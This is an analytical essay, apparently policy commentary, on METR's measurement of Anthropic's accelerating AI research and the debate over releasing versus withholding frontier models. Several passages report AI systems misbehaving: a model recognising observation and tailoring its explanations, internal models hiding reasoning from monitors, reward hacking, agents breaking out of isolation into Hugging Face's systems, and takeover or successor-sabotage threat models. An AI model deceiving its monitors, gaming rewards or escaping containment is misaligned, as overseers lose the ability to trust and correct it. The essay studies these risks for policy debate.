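METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training efficiency, records of how much code was written by staff and AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's account of this access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and it had the right to redact non-public information from the published version.

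The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Scripps News quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have progressed as much in one year as in the previous two.

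METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic increasing its training computing power faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading of that figure is that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made important contributions by itself.

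The employees' own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. For example, if half of a project's time goes to people's work and half to waiting for experiments, speeding up only the people's work 12 times would make the project about 1.8 times as fast.

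METR drew a more cautious conclusion than its main measurement suggested. It thought Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, making later progress look fast by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

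Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that test scores reveal much about real research. He cites OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. In that data, the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. He used little data from Anthropic because it had not published equally detailed figures. His criticism does not contradict METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks, but it is a good reason not to assume that "twice as fast" applies to everything Anthropic's researchers do.

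### What outsiders have to take on trust

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published case therefore relies heavily on the index, while METR's private judgment also drew on other material. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether a conclusion depended on it. It acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgment more than was ideal. Even people who saw all the evidence found it hard to interpret, and METR's own team disagreed.

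Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. The second reason is serious, because sharing methods that help a rival catch up can make a race more dangerous. But a company could also use it to justify hiding almost anything embarrassing about its research. An official with the power to demand the full report could judge whether the redactions were justified. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

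The study still gave people a basis for holding Anthropic to its own safety rules. Those rules include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of the company's research, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own assessment against the threshold. Cotra's conclusion depended partly on figures for unreleased models, which neither a product launch nor a system card would have given her.

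### Measuring the distance between internal and public models

METR's data included three unreleased models, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026 and the last in September or October. According to Mowshowitz, these models made it hard to argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos Preview and then gone back to its usual pace, as someone looking only at the public models could.

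Unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration less than the argument about them might suggest. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 and attributed the higher number to its inclusion of newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's number lies well within METR's confidence interval. The internal data therefore strengthen the case that progress kept accelerating, but they do not establish a precise difference between the public and private trends.

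The rate of progress also does not show how large the gap between internal and public systems is on any particular day. One commentator has derived an average gap of about 5 points on the capability index from the study. METR's own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, compares rates of growth and does not include that figure, so it should not be treated as METR's finding.

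Even an accurate gap in points would need translating into time. If a company's best score rises steadily and it releases each model after a fixed delay, then

gap in points = points gained per month × months of delay

At a hypothetical rate of progress of 15 points a year, a 5-point gap between a company's best model and its best public model corresponds to a four-month delay. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same gap corresponds to two months, and a four-month delay produces a 10-point gap. The gap could therefore widen even if the company doesn't hold its models back any longer. It also shrinks suddenly whenever the company releases its best model, so the average gap depends heavily on which dates are included.

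The index is a further difficulty because Anthropic calculates its version partly from internal tests. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, as Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out. Comparing models would also miss differences in computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. If so, a company's staff could do far more than the public even with the same model.

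### Withholding as publicity

Since GPT-2, critics have suspected that an AI company can attract attention by calling its system too dangerous to release. Axios expected Amodei's June essay to revive this accusation, along with the charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its position.

The announcement of Mythos Preview had commercial value. Anthropic could publish the best scores in the industry while most outsiders had no way to check them. The day after the announcement, Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked fourth on its index. Anthropic also gave its Glasswing partners $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview, so valuable customers got access to its strongest model before anyone else. R&D World interprets the restriction partly as a way to direct scarce computing power to such customers.

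The UK institute's tests and Mozilla's repairs suggest that the model had real and unusual abilities, whatever Anthropic gained by describing them. But those abilities do not show why Anthropic withheld the model. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which it presented as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Two months is a plausible time either to build safeguards or to find enough computing power to serve the public. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's safeguard tests and capacity plans from that spring could distinguish between these explanations much better than a reader of the system card.

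## The arguments for releasing and for keeping work internal

People disagree about whether Anthropic should have withheld Mythos Preview, regardless of whether it did so for safety or because it lacked computing power. Releasing a model could help governments and researchers understand powerful AI, but it could also equip criminals and competitors. For years people argued mostly about what the public would do with a model, but in 2026 the debate shifted to what companies were doing with models the public could not use.

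### Learning from use and time to adapt

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases systems that are each somewhat more capable than the last, so that the company and everyone else can learn from one before the next arrives. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that this avoids having only one chance to get a very powerful system right. Testers cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will try. OpenAI worried most about disinformation when it released GPT-3, but according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

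However, users can be harmed while companies learn these lessons, and some of that harm is avoidable. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery before the April 2025 update, since researchers had already described the problem. Learning from use also requires failures that people can see and recover from. A spammer leaves traces in a company's logs, but a model that behaves well whenever it detects a monitor could be in ordinary use for months without revealing much. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when OpenAI was watching it and changed its explanations to suit the study.

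Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the harms of continuous deployment came to outweigh the benefits. By November 2026 the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Frequent releases also give society time to adapt. Schools, employers and legislators adjust to systems they can see, and a company that improves its models in private only postpones that adjustment. If models improve by 10 points a year on some test, quarterly releases bring changes of 2.5 points each, while a single release after two years brings a change of 20 points.

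This argument is persuasive if development would go on at the same speed anyway. But releases can speed it up, as ChatGPT did when it alarmed Google and attracted investment. AI then advances in smaller steps, but people have less time overall. If Christiano was right that ChatGPT brought very advanced AI forward by only one to four weeks, the warning it gave was worth the lost time. Habryka thought ChatGPT had sped up development much more, and neither of them could measure the effect.

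### Outside scrutiny and concentrated power

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for wider scrutiny after OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems. He said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needed broad access to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Outsiders have ideas that a developer's staff lack, and they have no stake in making its product look safe. Security teams can also use a strong model to find flaws before attackers do.

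The break-in only partly supports Delangue. It happened during an internal test, so a later public release of the models could not have prevented it. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on records that customers would never see. A few people with deep access may learn more about a hidden fault than millions who can only chat with the model. AI Futures Notes accepts that selected researchers, businesses and policymakers could provide some of the benefits of release, but guesses that most would be lost without public release, because public use reveals what a model can do and makes society more aware of it. The evidence from legislatures after ChatGPT fits the point about awareness better than the one about hidden faults.

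The argument from power is that if only a company's own staff can use its best system, the advantages in science, business and politics go to whoever controls the company. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI to be widely available. He thinks competition among several companies with closed models is much safer than a single dominant laboratory, and that open weights add protection.

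Selling access to a model, though, lets more people use it while the developer keeps control. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT over its users' objections, and no ordinary customer has as much computing power as the developer. Releasing a model's weights does more to limit the developer's power, but it also lets strangers remove the model's safeguards. Naam says he would reconsider his position if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Many of his opponents do believe this, so their disagreement about power is largely a disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

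Releasing products also helps careful developers pay for research and computing, and commercial success can give them influence over laws and industry practice. The "race to the top" that Amodei describes relies on this influence. Mowshowitz objects that this approach encourages others to race, and that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

A company can also keep its standing without selling its best model immediately. The newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Yet Scripps News reported that investors valued the company at up to $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, and at about $1.3 trillion afterwards. Anthropic had other strong models to sell throughout, so a company with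 only one product might have suffered more.

### Misuse and help to rivals

The simplest argument for keeping a model internal is that some people would use it to do terrible things. Suppose one person in 100 million wants to make a biological weapon. A chatbot with a billion users would reach about ten such people. Each could rephrase a forbidden request hundreds of times and would need to get past the safeguards only once. A programme for 10,000 vetted engineers would probably include nobody like that.

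But withholding a model also denies it to defenders, and the benefit may not last. AI Futures Notes judges the risk of catastrophe from misuse of Mythos-level models to be quite low. It argues that delaying the first models with a more serious risk would probably reduce misuse in the short term, but that the effect over one to five years is unclear. Successive releases help people understand the danger and let more of them work on defences. If a long delay ended with the release of a much stronger model, society might be less prepared than if the intermediate models had been released too.

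The case for withholding a model may differ between biology and computer security. Attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. In computer security, a request that helps an attacker find a flaw often also helps the software's owner fix it. Withholding a model therefore makes the most sense when its refusals in biology are unreliable.

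Release also helps rival developers. They can train their own models on a public model's answers, or use the model to write code and run experiments. Either could help them catch up with the leader, which in a close race can leave the leader less room for caution. AI Futures Notes describes this as plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, but its guess is that the benefits are greater.

A company can make its public models refuse to help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Rivals can still learn from the models' other answers, and the refusals could also obstruct outside safety researchers whose work resembles frontier research. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Nobody knows how much longer that gap would be if the closed models had never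 been sold.

### Open weights and the marginal-risk test

Open weights make the worry about misuse harder to answer, because the developer can neither enforce safeguards nor recall the model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already make possible. An analyst using their test would work through six steps:

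1. Identify the threat, including who would cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Consider the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Criminals already send emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, and email providers already filter them. In an invented example, 100 in every million of these emails succeed without AI, 130 succeed when criminals use a closed chatbot, and 135 succeed when they use an open model. The open model's marginal risk is then five successes per million, and it may be smaller if better filters are easy to build. Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies of misuse with their six steps and found that the research was mostly too incomplete to establish the marginal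 risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe some of the evidence in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* In one much-discussed paper on biological weapons, open models provided information that was also on Wikipedia. In a later exercise by the research organisation RAND, people with access to open models planned attacks no better than people with only the internet. The evidence on image generators is less favourable to open release. People widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Microsoft could quickly fix a closed model that people had used in this way, but nobody could fix every copy of an open one.

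Seger, Dreksler and colleagues agree in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that openness has brought large benefits for most software and AI. But they argue that some highly capable models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits. They think developers should not release the weights of such models, at least at first, and suggest getting the benefits in other ways, such as controlled access for researchers and more public involvement in decisions about AI.

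The two papers differ most over what to do while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show that open models add to the risk, because restrictions also have downsides. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess extreme risks before they release the weights, because evidence that arrives after release will be little use. A company can release a hosted product and respond to evidence afterwards, but it can't do that with open weights, so Seger and colleagues have the better argument where the possible harm is catastrophic. Where the harm is modest or easy to defend against, Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test seems a sensible guide.

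The result of the test also depends on when the model is assessed. Users can retrain an open model and combine it with new tools, so it may be more dangerous in three years than when the developer assessed it. Comparing each model with what is already available can also let danger accumulate. If regulators accept any model that raises the success rate of some attack by no more than 5% over the previous model, ten releases could each pass and together raise the rate by 63%. AI21 Labs used a similar comparison in 2019 to justify the size of its text generator.

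The biological and cybersecurity evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor describe predates 2024 and is of little use for judging the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Researchers need to repeat the comparisons with current models, and ideally they would be independent, because companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to warn about open ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he believed many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine, but that cheaper competitors also threatened those companies.

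### Does society learn by waiting or by using?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might cause a disaster. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. If one happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. In the model, society does best by adopting the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

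Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators learn about harms by watching people use the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it later.

The crucial difference is whether knowledge comes with time or with use. For example, suppose a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also causes damage worth 40 a year. If it is harmful, each year of use produces a net loss of 30. The expected value of using it for a year without knowing is

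0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

Suppose also that only two years matter. If people know by the second year whether the technology is harmful, they can choose to use it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

| How people learn | Can they stop using it? | Adopt in year one | Wait in year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Yes | −2 + 7 = 5 | 7 |
| Only through use | Yes | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0 |
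| Only through use | No | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 |

If people learn about a technology simply as time passes, waiting to adopt it is better. If they learn only by using it, early adoption is better, because people who wait know no more a year later and still have no good reason to adopt. But if they cannot stop using the technology once they have adopted it, they learn too late to act on it, and waiting is better again. Open weights resemble this last case, while a hosted product is closer to the second.

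A small trial can be better than either choice. If letting a tenth of people use the technology reveals as much as letting everyone use it, the trial is worth −0.2 + 7 = 6.8. That might be true of a common fault such as flattery, which a few expert testers noticed in GPT-4o. But rare harms are harder to find in a limited release. If the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the number of users, the trial has only a 10% chance of finding it and is worth −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so full adoption, at 5, is better.

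Real developers learn in both ways, since they can run laboratory tests while the public waits. More importantly, the damage in both models comes from adoption, so none occurs while society delays it. But a company that withholds a frontier model from the public may already be using it to build the next one.

### The AI Futures argument against delay

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing models just before release is not enough. It compares such testing with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer, whereas an AI system can do harm before it has any customers.

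AI Futures Notes went further in the summer of 2026, arguing that companies and governments should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment. Its main concern is AI systems seizing power, either for their own ends or on behalf of a small group. It warns of a repeating process in which a company uses an AI system internally to develop a more capable one, then releases the new system to the public. If the new system can't or won't take over, the company also uses it internally to develop the next one.

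A dangerous system's goals would depend on the earlier system that helped build it. If the earlier system had bad goals and did most of the research, it could pass those goals on. The important mistakes would then be months or years old by the time officials tested the final system for release, so release may not be the best time to intervene, even if no catastrophe would happen before then. Delaying the release would not correct the mistakes, and would leave fewer outsiders able to see what was happening.

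AI Futures Notes expresses doubt that developers could keep the final system internal until it was really safe, if that system were capable of taking over. The system might appear safe when it wasn't, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would make developers very tempted to use its abilities. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights and release them.

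The argument for early release depends on companies continuing to develop at full speed internally. It is weaker if delaying a release also slows internal research, for example because the same safety staff have to approve both. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 came close to meeting this condition, because the company paused some releases, delayed the training of one model and limited the internal use of another. AI Futures Notes acknowledges that delaying public release could be a useful step towards slowing development, but asks people who want a delay for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves. It also calls its conclusions tentative.

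Outsiders may also lose more from delays in the future. According to *Model access for third parties*, before Mythos the strongest internal model was usually only slightly better than the strongest public one, so outsiders lost little by waiting a few weeks. The post predicts longer delays, mostly because governments will be more involved, and faster progress would put outsiders even further behind.

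### The debate inside the companies

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. The sources were unnamed and the article gives no count of employees on each side, so it is better evidence that the debate was happening than of how many people held each view.

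The sources worried partly about how the companies trained their models. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for raising its score without doing the task as intended, and more capable models are better at finding ways to do this. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

These are poor reasons for keeping a model internal and using it freely, because a model that deceives its monitors can do so wherever it runs. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The employees' description of the models, if accurate, supports the proposal to stop training more than the proposal to stop releasing.

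Some people in the debate suggested that companies could keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them for fields such as science and mathematics. OpenAI's unpublished model and its 722 published manuscripts show roughly how this could work. The public would get some of the benefits, with less opportunity for misuse. But outsiders would see only the work the company chose to share, and the company would still use the model for AI research.

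### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposal of 30 November deals with that internal research. As Lifland quotes it, the law would initially make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait considerably. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors, one after another, without people understanding what is going on.

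A company would keep doing research during the waiting period, but with its older models. Suppose the older model lets staff do two days' worth of unaided work in a day, and the new one lets them do three. In 90 days they do 180 days' worth of work instead of 270. With the new model, the missing 90 days' worth takes them 30 days, so the 90-day wait sets them back by 30 days. The delay would be longer if the new model were a larger improvement, and delays would add up over several models.

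Lifland reports estimates for a 60-to-90-day waiting period that begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one.

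The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, though the company may lengthen it later. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day rule would therefore matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept to it, although the delay attracted more headlines.

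That is hard to check from outside. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between this work and capabilities work. The line can be blurry, as RLHF was both a safety technique and a way to make chatbots more useful. Embedded evaluators could at least look at what staff were doing with a new model during the 14 days.

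### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast about AI, welcomed the waiting period but wanted the public to have the model during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed an industry-wide amendment that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton had suggested a few days earlier, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. AI Futures Notes had also favoured releasing models before using them for AI research, at least when the models were close to being able to automate that research.

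The amendment could make the delay much longer. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March but needs until 1 May to prepare its safeguards. Under a simple 90-day waiting period, the company could use the model for research from 30 May. Under Patel's rule, it would have to wait until 30 July. By then the public would have had three months to use the model and find its faults.

Patel expects that, without his rule, companies will keep more of their best models private. Preparing a release takes staff away from research, because they have to build safeguards, arrange secure hosting and improve model skills the company does not need itself, such as designing slides. Releases could also become unpopular if each new model threatened more jobs. A company might expect to earn far more by reaching much more powerful AI first than by selling its current models. His rule would change this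 calculation, because a company could not use a private model to get ahead.

He would let a company hold back a model until it had built proper safeguards, and he would allow public models to refuse to do frontier AI research. A company could therefore do as Anthropic did when it released the restricted Fable 5 and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for chosen users.

### Is a model too dangerous for the public also too dangerous for AI research?

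Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for internal research. He compares keeping such a model for research to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because the dog is not safe to take to the park. He thinks the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. Whether he is right depends on why the model is dangerous.

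If a model is unsafe to release because it misbehaves, it is usually unsafe to use internally too. A model that deceives people or secretly works towards its own goals would have more opportunities in a research laboratory than in a chat window. It could corrupt the next model's training data or leave weaknesses in the software meant to contain it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes subtler possibilities, such as altering results or leading researchers towards useless ideas. Customers can stop using an untrustworthy model, but damage to its successor may go unnoticed until the successor is in use.

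Some kinds of misbehaviour, though, matter less inside a laboratory than in a product. An AI agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files would be a bad product for people who let it control their computers, but a laboratory could run it on isolated machines with backups and check its work. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation while it trains and tests a model, and more on the model's own good behaviour as it gives the model wider access. However, isolation failed in the Hugging Face incident. It also does little about hidden sabotage, because researchers have to take the model's code or results out of the isolated system to use them.

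Misuse by outsiders is different. A model that always did what its user asked, including explaining how to make a biological weapon, would be extremely dangerous with a billion users. But a company's vetted researchers might use the same model for years without harming anyone. Because the model has no goals of its own to pass on, its unsuitability for the public is very little evidence that it would sabotage its successor.

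Patel anticipates this objection, arguing that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping with a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of rogue agents in a data centre. This is a good argument when both jobs depend on the same monitor, such as one that reads the model's written reasoning. But a public misuse filter has a harder job in some respects, because strangers try to fool it and it must not annoy millions of legitimate customers. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of a billion daily conversations would interrupt 10 million. If employees had 100,000 conversations a day, the same filter would produce 1,000 false alarms, which a team of people could review. A company could therefore use a much stricter filter internally, although large numbers of research agents would generate far more material to check.

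In November, Anthropic treated release and internal use as separate problems. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company paused releases because its misuse classifiers were inadequate, but limited one model's internal use to allow further testing and stronger monitoring. A model could therefore fail the standard for release but meet the one for internal use.

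When a company keeps a model internal, fewer people can misuse it, but those who can have a more powerful tool. Staff may have versions without the usual safeguards, which a malicious employee could exploit, and a spy or criminal could steal the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* therefore recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment and test models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, before staff use them.

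Public use would also not fully test whether a model was safe to use for research. If the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, as Patel would allow, customers will not see how it behaves when it does that work. A deceptive model might also behave well for 90 days. The public could still discover many other faults, and if a model lied about ordinary programming tasks, researchers would have good reason to distrust it with more important ones.

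The amendment could also encourage companies to release models too early. If a company could not use its best model for research until 90 days after release, each week it spent improving safeguards before release would delay that research by a week. The company might also try to satisfy the rule with a token release that was too expensive or restricted for many people to use. Regulators would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough and what counted as genuine public access.

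A model that was unsafe to release only because outsiders might misuse it could be an exception. Independent testers and selected users could work with it on less sensitive tasks for 90 days before the company used it for AI research. This would provide fewer of the benefits of public release, but the company would not have to choose between releasing a dangerous tool to the public and abandoning a model that had behaved well. A model that was unsafe because it deceived its monitors would not qualify.
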